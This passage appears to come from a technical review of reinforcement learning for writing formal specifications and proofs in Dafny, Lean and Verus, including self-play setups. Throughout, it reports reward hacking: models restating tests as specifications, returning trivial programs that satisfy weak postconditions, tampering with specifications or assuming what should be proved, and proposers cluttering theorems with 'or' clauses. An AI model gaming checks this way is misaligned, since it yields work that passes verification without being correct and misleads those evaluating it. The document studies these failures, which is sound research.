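Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement in best-of-four scores on AuXSpec-Test (43.6 of the 70.0 points at 27B and 58.4 of the 82.0 at 9B). On VERINA, fine-tuning contributed more, and reinforcement learning added 13.3 points at 27B and 24.9 at 9B. This is partly because the fine-tuned models had less room to improve on VERINA. It may also be because AuXSpec-Test accepts specifications by the same kinds of tests and judgements that supplied the reward. VERINA checks them against reference specifications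 on unseen tests, so its smaller gains are better evidence that the specifications themselves improved.

Reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model's occasional successes frequent and also let it solve problems it had not solved before. The fine-tuned 27B model solved 85.7% of AuXSpec-Test with 256 attempts per problem, while the final model solved 88.2% with eight attempts. When both had 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

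### What agreement between the postconditions establishes

The tests run only the executable postcondition, but a program's proof would use the declarative one. If the two differ, a specification could pass every test even though its declarative postcondition is wrong. After training, Wang and colleagues randomly selected one accepted specification for each problem that had at least one, and tried to prove that its two postconditions agreed. They succeeded for 99.2% of the selected specifications from the two final models.

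All 3,037 problems in their dataset had passed the tests and the judges, but the same check had found errors in 31 of them. In 19 of those, the error was in the declarative postcondition, which no test had run.

Both postconditions can contain the same misunderstanding of the problem and still agree. An expert review of the 300 test problems found nine such errors. Agreement is also weak evidence that the precondition is correct. The theorem covers only inputs that the precondition accepts, so a precondition that wrongly excludes inputs leaves fewer cases in which the postconditions must agree. Two members of the team reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90, and every error they found was in the precondition.

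Faulty tests can create such errors. In four problems in the dataset, a test labelled a valid input as invalid, and an automatic repair narrowed the precondition to exclude that input. A proof that some program satisfies the specification would not have exposed the error, because a narrower precondition makes the proof easier.

### Whether people could prove programs against them

Wang and colleagues used language-model agents to prove a reference program correct for each of the 300 test problems. The median proof is about 160 lines long overall, 63 lines for easy problems and 365 for hard ones. This is good evidence that specifications in this format can support program proofs. But the team had reviewed the reference specifications and corrected 22 of them, so the proofs don't show how hard it would be to prove programs correct against specifications that the trained models write.

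The reward gives the models no reason to make such proofs easier. The easiest specification to prove repeats the program's own algorithm, because the specification and the code then match almost word for word, but it also repeats any bug in the algorithm. The staged reward therefore penalises such specifications, which pushes the models towards conditions that are harder to prove.

How a condition is stated can also affect the length of a proof. Proofs that two postconditions agree had a median of 179 lines when the postconditions defined the answer as the smallest possible value, and 93 when they defined it as the largest. A model that earned some reward for provability might learn to choose equally strong formulations that are easier to prove, but it might also learn to drop clauses, as the Dafny models did.

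Adding a proof to the reward would take considerable compute. During training, the 27B model produced about 62,000 specifications that passed every stage. In the cases with usage records, proving that two postconditions agree took an agent a median of 128,000 tokens and about eight minutes. At that rate, one proof for each passing specification would take about eight billion tokens. Proofs of whole programs are longer, so they would probably take more.

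### Taking out one check at a time

Without a proof, the reward depends on mechanical checks and judgements of meaning. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from SpecRL's, removed each of these in turn on a simpler task, translating mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean. The reward is 1 if Lean compiles the statement and a language model judges that its meaning matches the original, and 0 otherwise. There is no program, and the statement's proof is again `sorry`.

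| Reward | Compiles | Judged to match | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile check only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Meaning check only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0.00% |

With only the compile check, the model learned to give the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. The paper's example is a theorem that asserts `False`, which compiles because `sorry` stands in for the proof. Requiring a proof would have ruled out `False`, which is unprovable, but a model could then have asserted `True` every time. With only the meaning check, the model copied sentences from the original problem into its answer, which preserves the meaning but is not Lean.

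Training with both checks raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's statements that passed both from 4.04% to 26.15% on ProofNet, a set of university-level problems. The training material included ProofNet, but without its reference translations. The increase was smaller on a separate set of textbook problems, from 2.4% to 9.6%. This reward gives no partial credit, so a staged reward is evidently not essential for progress from a low starting point.

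DeepSeek-V3, the judge that checked meaning during most of the training, wrongly accepted about 6% of deliberately altered ProofNet statements and wrongly rejected 23% of correct translations. Huang, Jin and colleagues also reviewed by hand 100 outputs each from their model, trained with reinforcement learning, and a system trained by imitation. The evaluation judge accepted more statements than the human reviewers did, but by about the same margin for both systems. They therefore found no evidence that their model had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

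Wang and colleagues ran similar experiments with their 9B model, and one of them shows how late a shortcut can appear. This run left out the language-model judges, so every specification that passed the tests earned full reward. At step 100 the judges would have seemed unnecessary, because 35.8% of the model's first attempts on AuXSpec-Test were acceptable, about the same as for the full reward at step 140. By step 150 the figure had dropped to 20.0%, even though the training reward was accepting 84.7% of specifications. The model had learned to restate the test cases as its specification. Specifications that gave the answer in place of a condition rose from 1.9% of its test answers at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150.

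VERINA allows the same shortcut. At step 150, 88.4% of that model's first attempts passed with test cases in the prompt, but only 52.0% passed without them.

Removing the tests and keeping the judges slowed learning but did not cause a similar collapse. After about 4,100 training prompts, 24.3% of first attempts at a specification were acceptable, compared with 34.9% under the full reward. Evidently the judges could partly replace the tests, at least over 150 steps. In FormaRL, training with any single check failed completely, but its compile check is a much weaker constraint than AuXSpec's tests.

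### Clauses that go missing without a reward

Models omit clauses from specifications even without a reward that favours easy proofs, so a missing clause may not be the result of such a reward. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The specifications were written in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The study involved no training and required no programs or proofs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed all tests for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

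One problem gives a list of stick lengths and asks for four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required a valid rectangle, but not the one with the smallest ratio. Kimi K2.6's specification required only two pairs of equal lengths, so it would accept sticks that are not in the list. Another problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

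Other specifications were too strong. One problem guarantees that all but at most one of its rectangles share a common point, and both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro left this guarantee out of the precondition. That makes the specification too strong, because a correct program that relies on the guarantee can't be proved without it. On a fourth problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition so complicated that it rejected correct answers.

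Agarwal and colleagues had Python attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex for 187 problems where the model wrote a wrong specification and each input had one right output. The model had solved 153 of them, so inability to solve the problems does not explain most of these failures. Its failures also varied between runs. It specified 75.6% of the problems correctly in at least one of three runs, but only 34.8% in all three.

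The feedback in the experiment may have encouraged weak specifications. The models could check their drafts against three sample tests, but none contained an invalid input or a wrong output, so a draft could fail for being too strict but not for being too weak. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should for 76.6% of problems, and for 57.8% they also rejected everything they should. Earlier training may also have contributed, since these models had already been through reinforcement learning whose rewards their developers have not fully described.

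Language-model judges often miss such omissions. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it accepted 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. Wang and colleagues use judges only on specifications that have already passed the tests, and any errors left in those are likely to be subtler.

Researchers need to know how often the model omitted such clauses before training, or under a different reward, to attribute a missing clause to the reward. Yan and colleagues' experiment provides both comparisons. Their fine-tuned models already proved many weak specifications, and training on verification alone raised the share of weak ones.

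## Observed training runs on tasks whose specifications vary in strength

When the task supplies the specification, a model can't drop a hard clause, but the task's author may already have left it out. The choice of tasks then sets the balance between proof success and specification strength, as the weights did in the earlier calculation. Max Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes three training runs of this kind in Dafny.

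### The first run

Tan started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the model family that Yan and colleagues used. The tasks came from the Dafny part of *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether models can write code that meets a given formal specification. For the first run, Tan used only problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. Each prompt contained a plain-language description, a specification, any helper functions and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 prompts for training and 265 for validation.

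An answer received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it failed verification but Dafny could compile it with verification switched off, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause or bypassed the proof, for instance with `assume false`. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, and training used DAPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

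The table gives the rewards for this run and for a second run on filtered tasks, described below. The last column is the author's own calculation of the range of verification rates that could produce each validation reward, given that unproved programs can earn 0.1.

| Run | Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward | Verification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before training | – | 0.022 | 0–2% |
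| First | Best (step 430) | 0.595 | 0.581 | 53–58% |
| First | Final (step 500) | 0.752 | 0.539 | 49–54% |
| Filtered tasks | Before training | – | 0.003 | 0–0.3% |
| Filtered tasks | Best (step 120) | 0.197 | 0.247 | 16–25% |
| Filtered tasks | Final (step 150) | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0–10% |

In the first run, the model went from verifying almost none of the validation problems to verifying more than half. Tan interprets the later drop in validation score from 0.581 to 0.539 as overfitting, because the training reward kept rising. The drop alone is weak evidence of this. Each evaluation used one answer to each of 265 prompts, which makes the drop less than 1.5 times the standard error of either score. The peak is also the highest of about a hundred evaluations, which biases it upward. The gap between training and validation reward is larger than the drop, although the reward at a single training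 step covers only 16 prompts.

The two sets contain 883 prompts in total, but the benchmark lists only 677 Dafny tasks from APPS, and the thesis does not explain the difference. If some problems appear in both sets, the validation reward overstates how well the training carries over to new problems.

### What the model learned to write

At every checkpoint, the training software logged the model's answers to five of the validation prompts. Tan read these answers and found what the thesis calls specification hacking.

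One of the five, Cowbell Packing, has a single postcondition, `result >= 0`. The model's whole program was `result := 0`, which Dafny correctly accepted because it satisfies that postcondition.

Another task, Farm-area, is to compute the area of a farm that is still usable. Its postcondition requires the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper that the prompt defines as `a * b - a - b + 1`. The model's program called the helper and returned its value.

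The Cowbell Packing specification is weak enough that a useless program can satisfy it. The Farm-area specification is as strong as possible, because it allows exactly one output for each input, and the model's program returns the right area. But the model earned full reward without working anything out. This is hard to avoid when the answer is a formula, because a complete specification more or less has to state the formula. Wang and colleagues met the same difficulty when they penalised specifications that compute the answer.

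Neither program breaks a rule, and both would meet the thesis's stricter definition of success, which requires an unaltered specification and no bypassed proof. A check for tampering can't detect a specification that was weak from the start.

Tan also saw answers settle into short templates that built but did not verify. Such templates are a safe choice because a program that returns a constant earns 1 where the specification is weak enough to accept it and 0.1 for building elsewhere. If 53% of tasks accepted such a program, a model that wrote nothing else would score about 0.58, which was the best validation reward in the first run.

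The thesis doesn't establish that this is where the reward came from. Five prompts are about 2% of the validation set. The logged answers became shorter and more alike during training, but they would also become more alike if the model were settling on correct solutions, so the evidence for hacking is the programs themselves. To measure how much weak tasks matter, someone would have to train the same model twice, once on the weak specifications and once on strengthened versions of the same problems, and test both models on strong specifications.

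### Filtering the tasks

For the second run, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the specification captures the described problem, how much of the solution it leaks, and how difficult the task is. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. The printed rule for leakage repeats the label for faithfulness, apparently by mistake, but according to the text, the filter allowed some leakage. This left 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing.

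Of the 677 APPS tasks, 196 (29%) remained, compared with 58% of the tasks from the other sources. *A benchmark for vericoding* gives the same APPS tasks a quality score of 97.7 out of 100. The table with that score also counts placeholder values and near-duplicates, but those counts would not include a weak postcondition such as `result >= 0`.

Suppose the filter would also have kept 29% of the first run's validation problems. Even if the model had verified all of those, they would account for only about half of its successes at the peak, so at least about half would be on problems that the filter rejects. Some rejected problems were merely easy, so this rough bound does not directly measure how much hacking occurred.

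*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) bears on how far to trust a language model's scores. It checks the "strong" and "weak" labels on 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks, one of them VeriEquivBench, by Zeng and colleagues. To show that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them until one gives a different output from the original. To show that a specification is strong, it builds on Zeng and colleagues' test of whether a specification allows only one output.

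By this standard 3,323 of the specifications, or 85%, are weak. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. People assigned the labels in the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, and made only 20 errors in 218, but 19 of those were also weak specifications labelled strong. One mislabelled task asks how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`, the same as in Cowbell Packing. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also verifies.

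The error rates don't transfer directly to Tan's filter, which used a different model, different tasks and a three-point score. The standard also counts correct specifications as weak when a problem has several right answers. But most of the errors are weak specifications judged strong, and if Claude Opus 4.5 makes the same kind, some weak tasks remain among the 1,149. Such a certificate would catch them but not Farm-area, which passes as strong, so a filter also needs a test for leaked answers.

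Weak tasks also occur outside APPS. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in Dafny2Verus, a collection of proof problems for the Rust verifier Verus, had conditions that are always true. A language model judged each task five times with slightly different prompts, and 67 tasks remained after the majority vote.

### Why the second run's reward fell

On the filtered tasks, the test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 within 30 steps. With 230 test problems, the fall is more than four standard errors, so random variation in the sampled answers is not a plausible cause. However, the thesis reports only one such run, and another might have gone differently.

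Tan notes that overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090. Tan suggests instead that the harder tasks are responsible, because more groups provide no signal on them. A lack of signal can explain why learning was slow or stopped, but not why the model got worse.

The partial credit for building fits the results better. Both final rewards are close to 0.1, which is what a model earns if all of its programs build and none verifies. In groups without a proof, this credit favours any program that builds, and a short template builds more reliably than a serious attempt with several invariants. A model that drifted towards templates for this reason would lose the proofs it had learned to find and end up near 0.1 on both training and test problems.

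Alternatively, training may have become unstable, with no drift penalty to keep the model near its starting point. If its answers had stopped being valid Dafny, the reward would have been falling toward zero, and 0.097 might be a value recorded during that fall. Separate counts of programs that built and programs that verified would distinguish these two explanations, but the thesis gives only the combined reward for this run.

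The two runs differed in more than the filter. In the second run, the tasks came from eight sources, and the model had to return its code in a structured format with separate fields. The second run also made only about 21 updates per pass through its data, whereas 919 prompts in batches of 16 would give 57. Either the batches were larger, the training set was smaller, or the run discarded most groups as uninformative. The lower reward is therefore not a clean measure of how much weak specifications had inflated the first run's reward.

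### Several attempts and a larger penalty

The third run used the filtered tasks again. After a failed attempt, the model received Dafny's error messages and could try again, up to four attempts in all. A proof on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced that by a quarter. The penalty for altering the specification or bypassing the proof was now 0.5, and the penalty for an unreadable answer was 0.1.

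The thesis reports an improvement in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 9.7% is the final reward of the second run, in which the 7B model may have verified anywhere from none to 9.7% of the problems. The 31.1% is the share of problems that a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solved within four attempts at the end of its training. That model began at 5.4% and peaked at 32.5%, so training helped it a great deal. But the model, the training method, the number of attempts and the reward all changed together, as Tan acknowledges, and no comparison separates their effects.

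Repeated attempts directly added few proofs. Of 90 logged validation episodes that ended in a proof, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. In more than half of the training episodes that began with a failure, the model's answers later shrank to empty or nearly empty. On one task, the model wrote a loop with invariants that Dafny could not quite prove, then replaced it with an empty body. Both programs build but neither verifies, so both receive a reward of 0.1.

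The run kept the 0.1 reward for building and used the same filtered tasks, but its results fell only slightly after the peak, whereas the second run collapsed. Credit for building evidently does not ruin a run by itself. It may ruin a run only when proofs are so rare that few groups contain one to outrank the templates.

The penalty of 0.5 affects more than the incentive to cheat. One example is a group of four answers in which one alters the specification, two fail to build, and one builds but does not verify (the author calculated the figures using standard GRPO).

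| Answer | Advantage if altering earns 0 | Advantage if altering earns −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the specification | −0.58 | −1.71 |
| Fails to build (two answers) | −0.58 | +0.43 |
| Builds but does not verify | +1.73 | +0.85 |

A reward of zero discourages altering the specification no more than it discourages a syntax error. The penalty discourages it more strongly, but also makes the advantage of the two broken programs positive. This side effect disappears once the model stops altering specifications. The thesis doesn't report how often either model tried to alter the specification, so the effect of the penalty in these runs is unknown.

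### Tampering and weak tasks in another set of runs

Ma and colleagues, whose graded reward appears in the earlier calculation, report how often their models tampered. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed their integrity check, depending on model size. The rate fell in every DafnyBench run and ended near zero for the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters.

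Their penalties are larger than Tan's. Altering the specification carries a penalty of 1 and using an assumption in place of a proof carries a penalty of 3, while a complete proof brings a bonus of 2. An episode with no submission scores −1.5, so submitting nothing scores better than assuming what should be proved. In one logged episode, no program could satisfy the given specification. The model recognised this and used an unchecked assumption in place of a proof, which the verifier accepted and the integrity check rejected. In its next turn, it considered whether a differently worded assumption would be accepted. A specification that is too strong can thus push a model towards cheating, much as a weak one lets it succeed with an empty program.

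The size of these penalties may matter less than it seems. The comparison run, where the reward was either 1 or 0, also gave no reward for tampering, and Ma and colleagues don't report how often that model tried it.

They removed tasks that left nothing for the model to write and tasks that still contained a way around the proof. They did not remove tasks with weak specifications, so some of their successes could be like Cowbell Packing. Two results on DafnyBench are consistent with that. Training added 27.4 points to the largest model's success rate when it wrote both code and proof, but only 9.3 points when the code was fixed and it wrote only the proof. A model can exploit a weak specification by choosing a simpler program only if it writes the code itself. However, a model that writes its own code can also choose code that does the intended job and is easier to prove. A second model trained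 on proofs also helped when the model wrote both, which accounts for 4.8 points of the difference.

Results by benchmark don't show how proof success varies with specification strength either. In SWE-Proof, a set of tasks based on real changes to Python projects, the median specification has eight postconditions, compared with two in DafnyBench. The trained model still verified all of the held-out SWE-Proof programs. However, the padded specifications in Yan and colleagues' experiment showed that the number of clauses is a poor guide to strength, and Ma and colleagues don't report success rates by strength.

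*AxDafny* (2026) comes closer to the needed measurement, although it evaluates an agent without training it. It reports success separately for easy, medium and hard contest problems, then translates the verified programs into Python and runs them on the contest's original tests. A program that verifies but fails those tests, as `result := 0` presumably would for Cowbell Packing, probably has a weak or wrong specification. Repeating these tests at every training checkpoint would show whether a rising verification rate came from better programs or from weak specifications.

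## Experiments in which the model sets its own problems

Tan and Ma and colleagues took their tasks from existing collections. In self-play, the model also writes the tasks. One copy, the proposer, writes specifications or theorems, and another, the solver, tries to prove them. The name comes from programs that learned board games by playing against themselves, though *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) points out that a prover and the model that supplies its theorems cooperate rather than compete.

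When the model sets its own problems, the conflict between proof success and specification strength extends to which problems it writes. If trainers reward the proposer for every problem the solver solves, it does best by writing trivial ones, and if they reward it for every failure, it does best by writing problems that have no solution. Either choice can lead to curriculum collapse, in which training narrows to problems that are easy or alike and reward stays high while learning stops.

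### What a pass-rate rule selects

Most designs aim for problems that the solver sometimes solves. They estimate difficulty from the pass rate, the share of the solver's attempts that the verifier accepts, but they differ in how they use that rate.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, train the proposer on theorems whose pass rate is above 0 and at most 1/4. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, give the proposer a reward of 1 minus the pass rate, or 0 if no attempt solved the problem or it is among the easiest 30% of its batch. They multiply this reward by a quality score, described below. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, do not reward the proposer. They label each problem easy (a pass rate of at least 0.8), medium (0.2 to 0.8), hard (above 0 but below 0.2) or impossible (0), then show the proposer labelled examples and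 ask for a new problem at a stated level.

Suppose a proposer writes three specifications for a method that takes an array of natural numbers and returns an integer `m`, and the solver makes eight attempts at a program and proof for each. The trivial specification is `m >= -1`, which a program that returns 0 satisfies, so all eight attempts succeed. For the complete specification of Max, two attempts succeed. The contradictory specification requires `m` to occur in the array and to be larger than every element, so no attempt succeeds. The table shows how each rule treats the three specifications (author's calculation).

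| Rule | Trivial (8 of 8) | Complete (2 of 8) | Contradictory (0 of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the pass rate | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pay the failure rate | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dong and Ma | rejects | keeps | rejects |
| Bailey and colleagues, before the quality score | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wilf and colleagues | labels easy | labels medium | labels impossible |

The 0.75 in the fourth row applies if the complete specification is not among the easiest 30% of the batch. It could be among them if the rest of the batch were hard enough.

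Eight attempts give a noisy estimate of difficulty, which changes what the fourth rule favours. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the expected payment, ignoring the cut-off for easy problems, is

$$(1-q) - (1-q)^8.$$

This peaks at a $q$ of about 0.26. Very hard problems usually earn nothing because the solver fails every attempt, even though the formula appears to give the highest reward to the hardest problem the solver can solve. At a success rate of 1%, Dong and Ma's 32 attempts raise the chance of seeing a success from 8% to 28%.

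None of these rules measures specification strength. Consider a fourth specification with a single postcondition:

```
ensures forall k: int :: (k*k*k - k) % 6 == 0
```

This is a fact about integers. It doesn't mention `m`, so it allows every output, but Dafny may need help to prove it. If two of eight attempts succeed, every rule in the table treats this empty specification the same as the complete specification of Max.

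### Verified programs

Wilf and colleagues apply self-play to Rust programs with the verifier Verus. Their proposer starts from the 274 specifications in Dafny2Verus, the collection in which *ExVerus* found many conditions that are always true. Each prompt shows twelve specifications, three from each of four difficulty classes. The requests are split equally between the classes, so a quarter are for an impossible problem.

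The solver is a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 3 billion parameters, and it makes ten attempts at each specification. After each round, Wilf and colleagues fine-tune the original model again on one verified solution for each solved problem. They chose this over GRPO because Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, which GRPO would then penalise. Under their method, a solved problem contributes one training example however hard it is, and trivial problems are more likely to be solved.

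New specifications must be well-formed and not duplicate earlier ones. To check that a specification is well-formed, Wilf and colleagues attach a placeholder program that Verus accepts without proof. This test should let through both `requires false`, which makes any program verify, and `ensures false`. Judged by pass rate, the first would then count as easy and the second as impossible.

The next table gives the share of single attempts that verified, in percent, on three sets of problems. MBPP and HumanEval are programming exercises with specifications in Verus, and neither was in the training data here. The last column averages these scores with those for five and ten attempts. (The average in the top row is the author's own calculation.)

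| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proposed problems | 34.46 | 10.99 | 10.99 | 30.25 |
| Full method | 65.63 | 25.25 | 16.18 | 43.31 |
| Train on unverified solutions too | 31.82 | 11.31 | 7.75 | 27.90 |
| No difficulty labels on the examples | 60.16 | 23.03 | 13.83 | 40.87 |
| The same examples in every prompt | 54.95 | 20.28 | 14.25 | 38.71 |
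| Ask only for hard problems | 64.50 | 21.73 | 13.60 | 41.66 |
| Ask only for easy problems | 58.70 | 21.26 | 15.87 | 40.13 |
| Show only easy examples, ask for hard problems | 54.29 | 16.95 | 14.83 | 38.10 |

The problems the model proposes clearly help, and the gains on MBPP and HumanEval suggest that many of them required real proofs. Their difficulty matters less. A mixture of easy and hard problems did best. Asking only for easy problems lowered scores by 3.2 points on average, and asking only for hard ones lowered them by 1.7, but several differences on individual sets are within the variation between runs.

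These comparisons are also a weak test of difficulty targets, because the proposer often missed them. Average pass rates were 0.55 for problems requested as easy, 0.45 for medium and 0.36 for hard. The standard deviations were between 0.39 and 0.47, close to the maximum possible for such averages, so most problems must have had pass rates near 0 or 1, whatever the requested difficulty.

Variety mattered more than the labels. With fresh examples in each prompt, 45.3% of the proposed specifications were unique, compared with 29.3% with fixed examples. But fresh examples also gave the solver 2.26 times as many solvable problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. In a separate experiment, increasing the proposals from 4,000 to 32,000 per round raised the Dafny2Verus score from 59.5% to 74.3%, or about five points per doubling. At that rate, having fewer solvable problems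 would account for about six of the 10.7 points that the fixed prompt lost on Dafny2Verus.

Increasing the number of proposals also raised the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the HumanEval score stayed at about 14%. Generating more problems from the same seeds may mostly help with problems that resemble those seeds.

Spreading proposals over several rounds also helped. With the total held at 1,000 proposed problems, the Dafny2Verus score was 21.0% with one round and 42.3% with five. This fits the idea that the proposer should adapt to the solver, though five rounds also give the solver more attempts at the original problems.

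Wilf and colleagues describe the verifier as a training signal that a model can't exploit, which is true for false proofs but not for weak specifications like the one for Cowbell Packing. No reward pushes their proposer toward such specifications, because it learns only from examples in the prompt. They did not measure how many weak specifications the proposer wrote, so their results cannot show whether its specifications became weaker or stronger over the rounds.

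### Theorems

In Dong and Ma's system, one model both proposes and proves theorems, and in this case training does change how it proposes. The model receives a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) used in that proof. It then writes a new theorem, called a conjecture until it is proved. Most of the original theorems come from LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 mathematical statements translated into Lean.

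Besides the limits on pass rate, Dong and Ma use three rules to choose conjectures for training the proposer:

- The proof of the conjecture must use the supplied lemma, which keeps the conjecture related to the original theorem.
- They divide the length of the shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and discard the lowest 20%. This removes long statements with short proofs.
- They give more weight to conjectures that resemble statements the model has not yet proved. Each unproved statement adds weight to the conjecture most similar to it, and a cap stops a few conjectures from dominating.

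The weighting was a response to curriculum collapse. In early experiments, most conjectures after several rounds were about algebraic manipulation, even when the original theorems included number theory. Dong and Ma attribute this partly to the many inequalities in LeanWorkbook. They also limit any one lemma to a tenth of the prompts, because a few lemmas, such as the fact that squares are nonnegative, came up far more often than others.

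The model got much more feedback from theorems it proposed itself than from the fixed set. At one checkpoint in a version of the experiment that used the proof assistant Isabelle, the model made 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 unproved statements and produced 131 correct proofs, so it solved at most 0.17% of the statements. It proved at least 47% of its own conjectures. In Lean, the model eventually proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The earlier best from training on a fixed set was 13.2%, achieved with a different model.

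Dong and Ma tested the value of conjectures by retraining the final model with and without their proofs. Given 128 attempts per problem, the model trained with those proofs solved 61.2% of miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level mathematics problems, compared with 58.3% for the model trained without them. On ProofNet, the university-level set, the figures were 19.5% and 17.4%. They did not remove the lemma rule, the length rule or the weighting one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

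Some of the printed conjectures are the mathematical equivalent of weak specifications. One assumes that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and add up to 1, then claims two inequalities, one of them being

$$\frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2} + \frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2} + \frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2} \ge \frac{3}{4}.$$

Every denominator is 1, so the left side is 3. The other inequality also has a bound of 3/4 on a sum that is never below 9. In another example, the original theorem implies that a remainder is 0, but the conjecture claims only that it is at most 1. Dong and Ma acknowledge that this bound is loose, but suggest the problem may help the model connect techniques from algebra and number theory.

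### Difficulty that comes from clutter

Bailey and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, ran self-play for longer and found a different kind of collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised for Lean, on 3,323 mathematics problems. For each unsolved problem, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one, and the solver attempted both eight times.

A third copy of the model, called the Guide, scores the quality of each proposed problem. It rates relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy of the assumptions as 0 or 1. The score is

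$$\max\bigl(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it 0. The proposer's reward is this score times the pass-rate payment, so a tidy problem that the solver never solves earns nothing. Within the score, however, one quality can make up for another. A completely irrelevant problem with a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions still gets 3 out of a possible 8.

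Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write long conclusions that joined many statements with "or". Fewer than 10% of the original problems had such a conclusion, but the share among proposed problems rose to more than 80%. The average length of the proposed problems grew to nearly ten times that of the originals. The added statements make the proof harder to find but the theorem weaker, because "A or B" guarantees less than either part alone, just as `||` between two postconditions allows any output that either one allows.

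This proposer also gave the solver many more problems it could solve, but the extra problems did not help it with the original set. The amount of training data alone would therefore be a misleading measure of success.

Bailey and colleagues compared four versions. For each run, they fitted a curve to the share of original problems solved so far and used the curve's limit to estimate the share the run would eventually solve.

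| Version | Aims at an unsolved problem | Trains the proposer | Uses the Guide | Result on the original problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | fitted limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | fitted limit of 65.5% |
| Fixed proposer | yes | no | no | worse than both, but better than no proposed problems |
| No target problem | no | yes | no | no better than no proposed problems |

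The collapse into clutter was dramatic, but it reduced measured performance only modestly. The fitted limits differ by 1.6 points, which is not much larger than the uncertainty: refitting the main run's curve on random halves of its data moved its limit by about 1.1 points. The version with the Guide was also ahead throughout training, which is more convincing evidence of a difference.

Aiming at an unsolved problem seems to matter more. The "No Guide" version, which shows the proposer such a problem, improved on ordinary training, while the "No target problem" version, which differs mainly in not showing one, did not. A fixed proposer can't learn to exploit its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote, so fewer of them were useful.

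The low share of "or" conclusions under the Guide is weaker evidence than it appears. Bailey and colleagues looked for flaws in the problems proposed during a long trial run, then wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark those flaws down. The instructions specifically penalise unrelated alternatives joined by "or", so the low share confirms only that the Guide follows them. The solve rate is the independent test of whether this helps. Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems and propose training it on which problems led to progress, but they have not tested this.

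The solver can collapse as well. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its answers quickly lost their randomness. It then solved most problems either every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. The final result was essentially the same as training with CISPO on the original problems alone. Their main method avoids this collapse by training only on correct proofs of problems with a pass rate of at most one half. They suggest that CISPO could work with an entropy bonus or a drift penalty, but they did not test this either.

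### Variety that is only on the surface

Self-play on general reasoning problems outside formal proof narrows in a similar way. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposer settles early on a few question templates that satisfy its reward, around the time when earlier work found that the solver stops improving.

Such narrowing can be hard to see. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls one form of it the "diversity illusion", which *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) explains as surface variation that hides repetition in meaning. For example, a text comparison would count specifications for finding the largest element and the largest price as different, although the same loop and invariants prove both. The share of unique specifications in Wilf and colleagues' experiment may therefore overstate their variety. *R-Diverse*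 combines a penalty based on a memory of earlier questions with a measure of variety based on the skills a question requires, and reports sustained improvement. Dong and Ma's weighting has a similar purpose, since they compare statements by the model's internal representation of them rather than their wording. They don't report how much it helped, and *LeanConjecturer* (2025) still lists concentration on particular topics as a weakness of their system.

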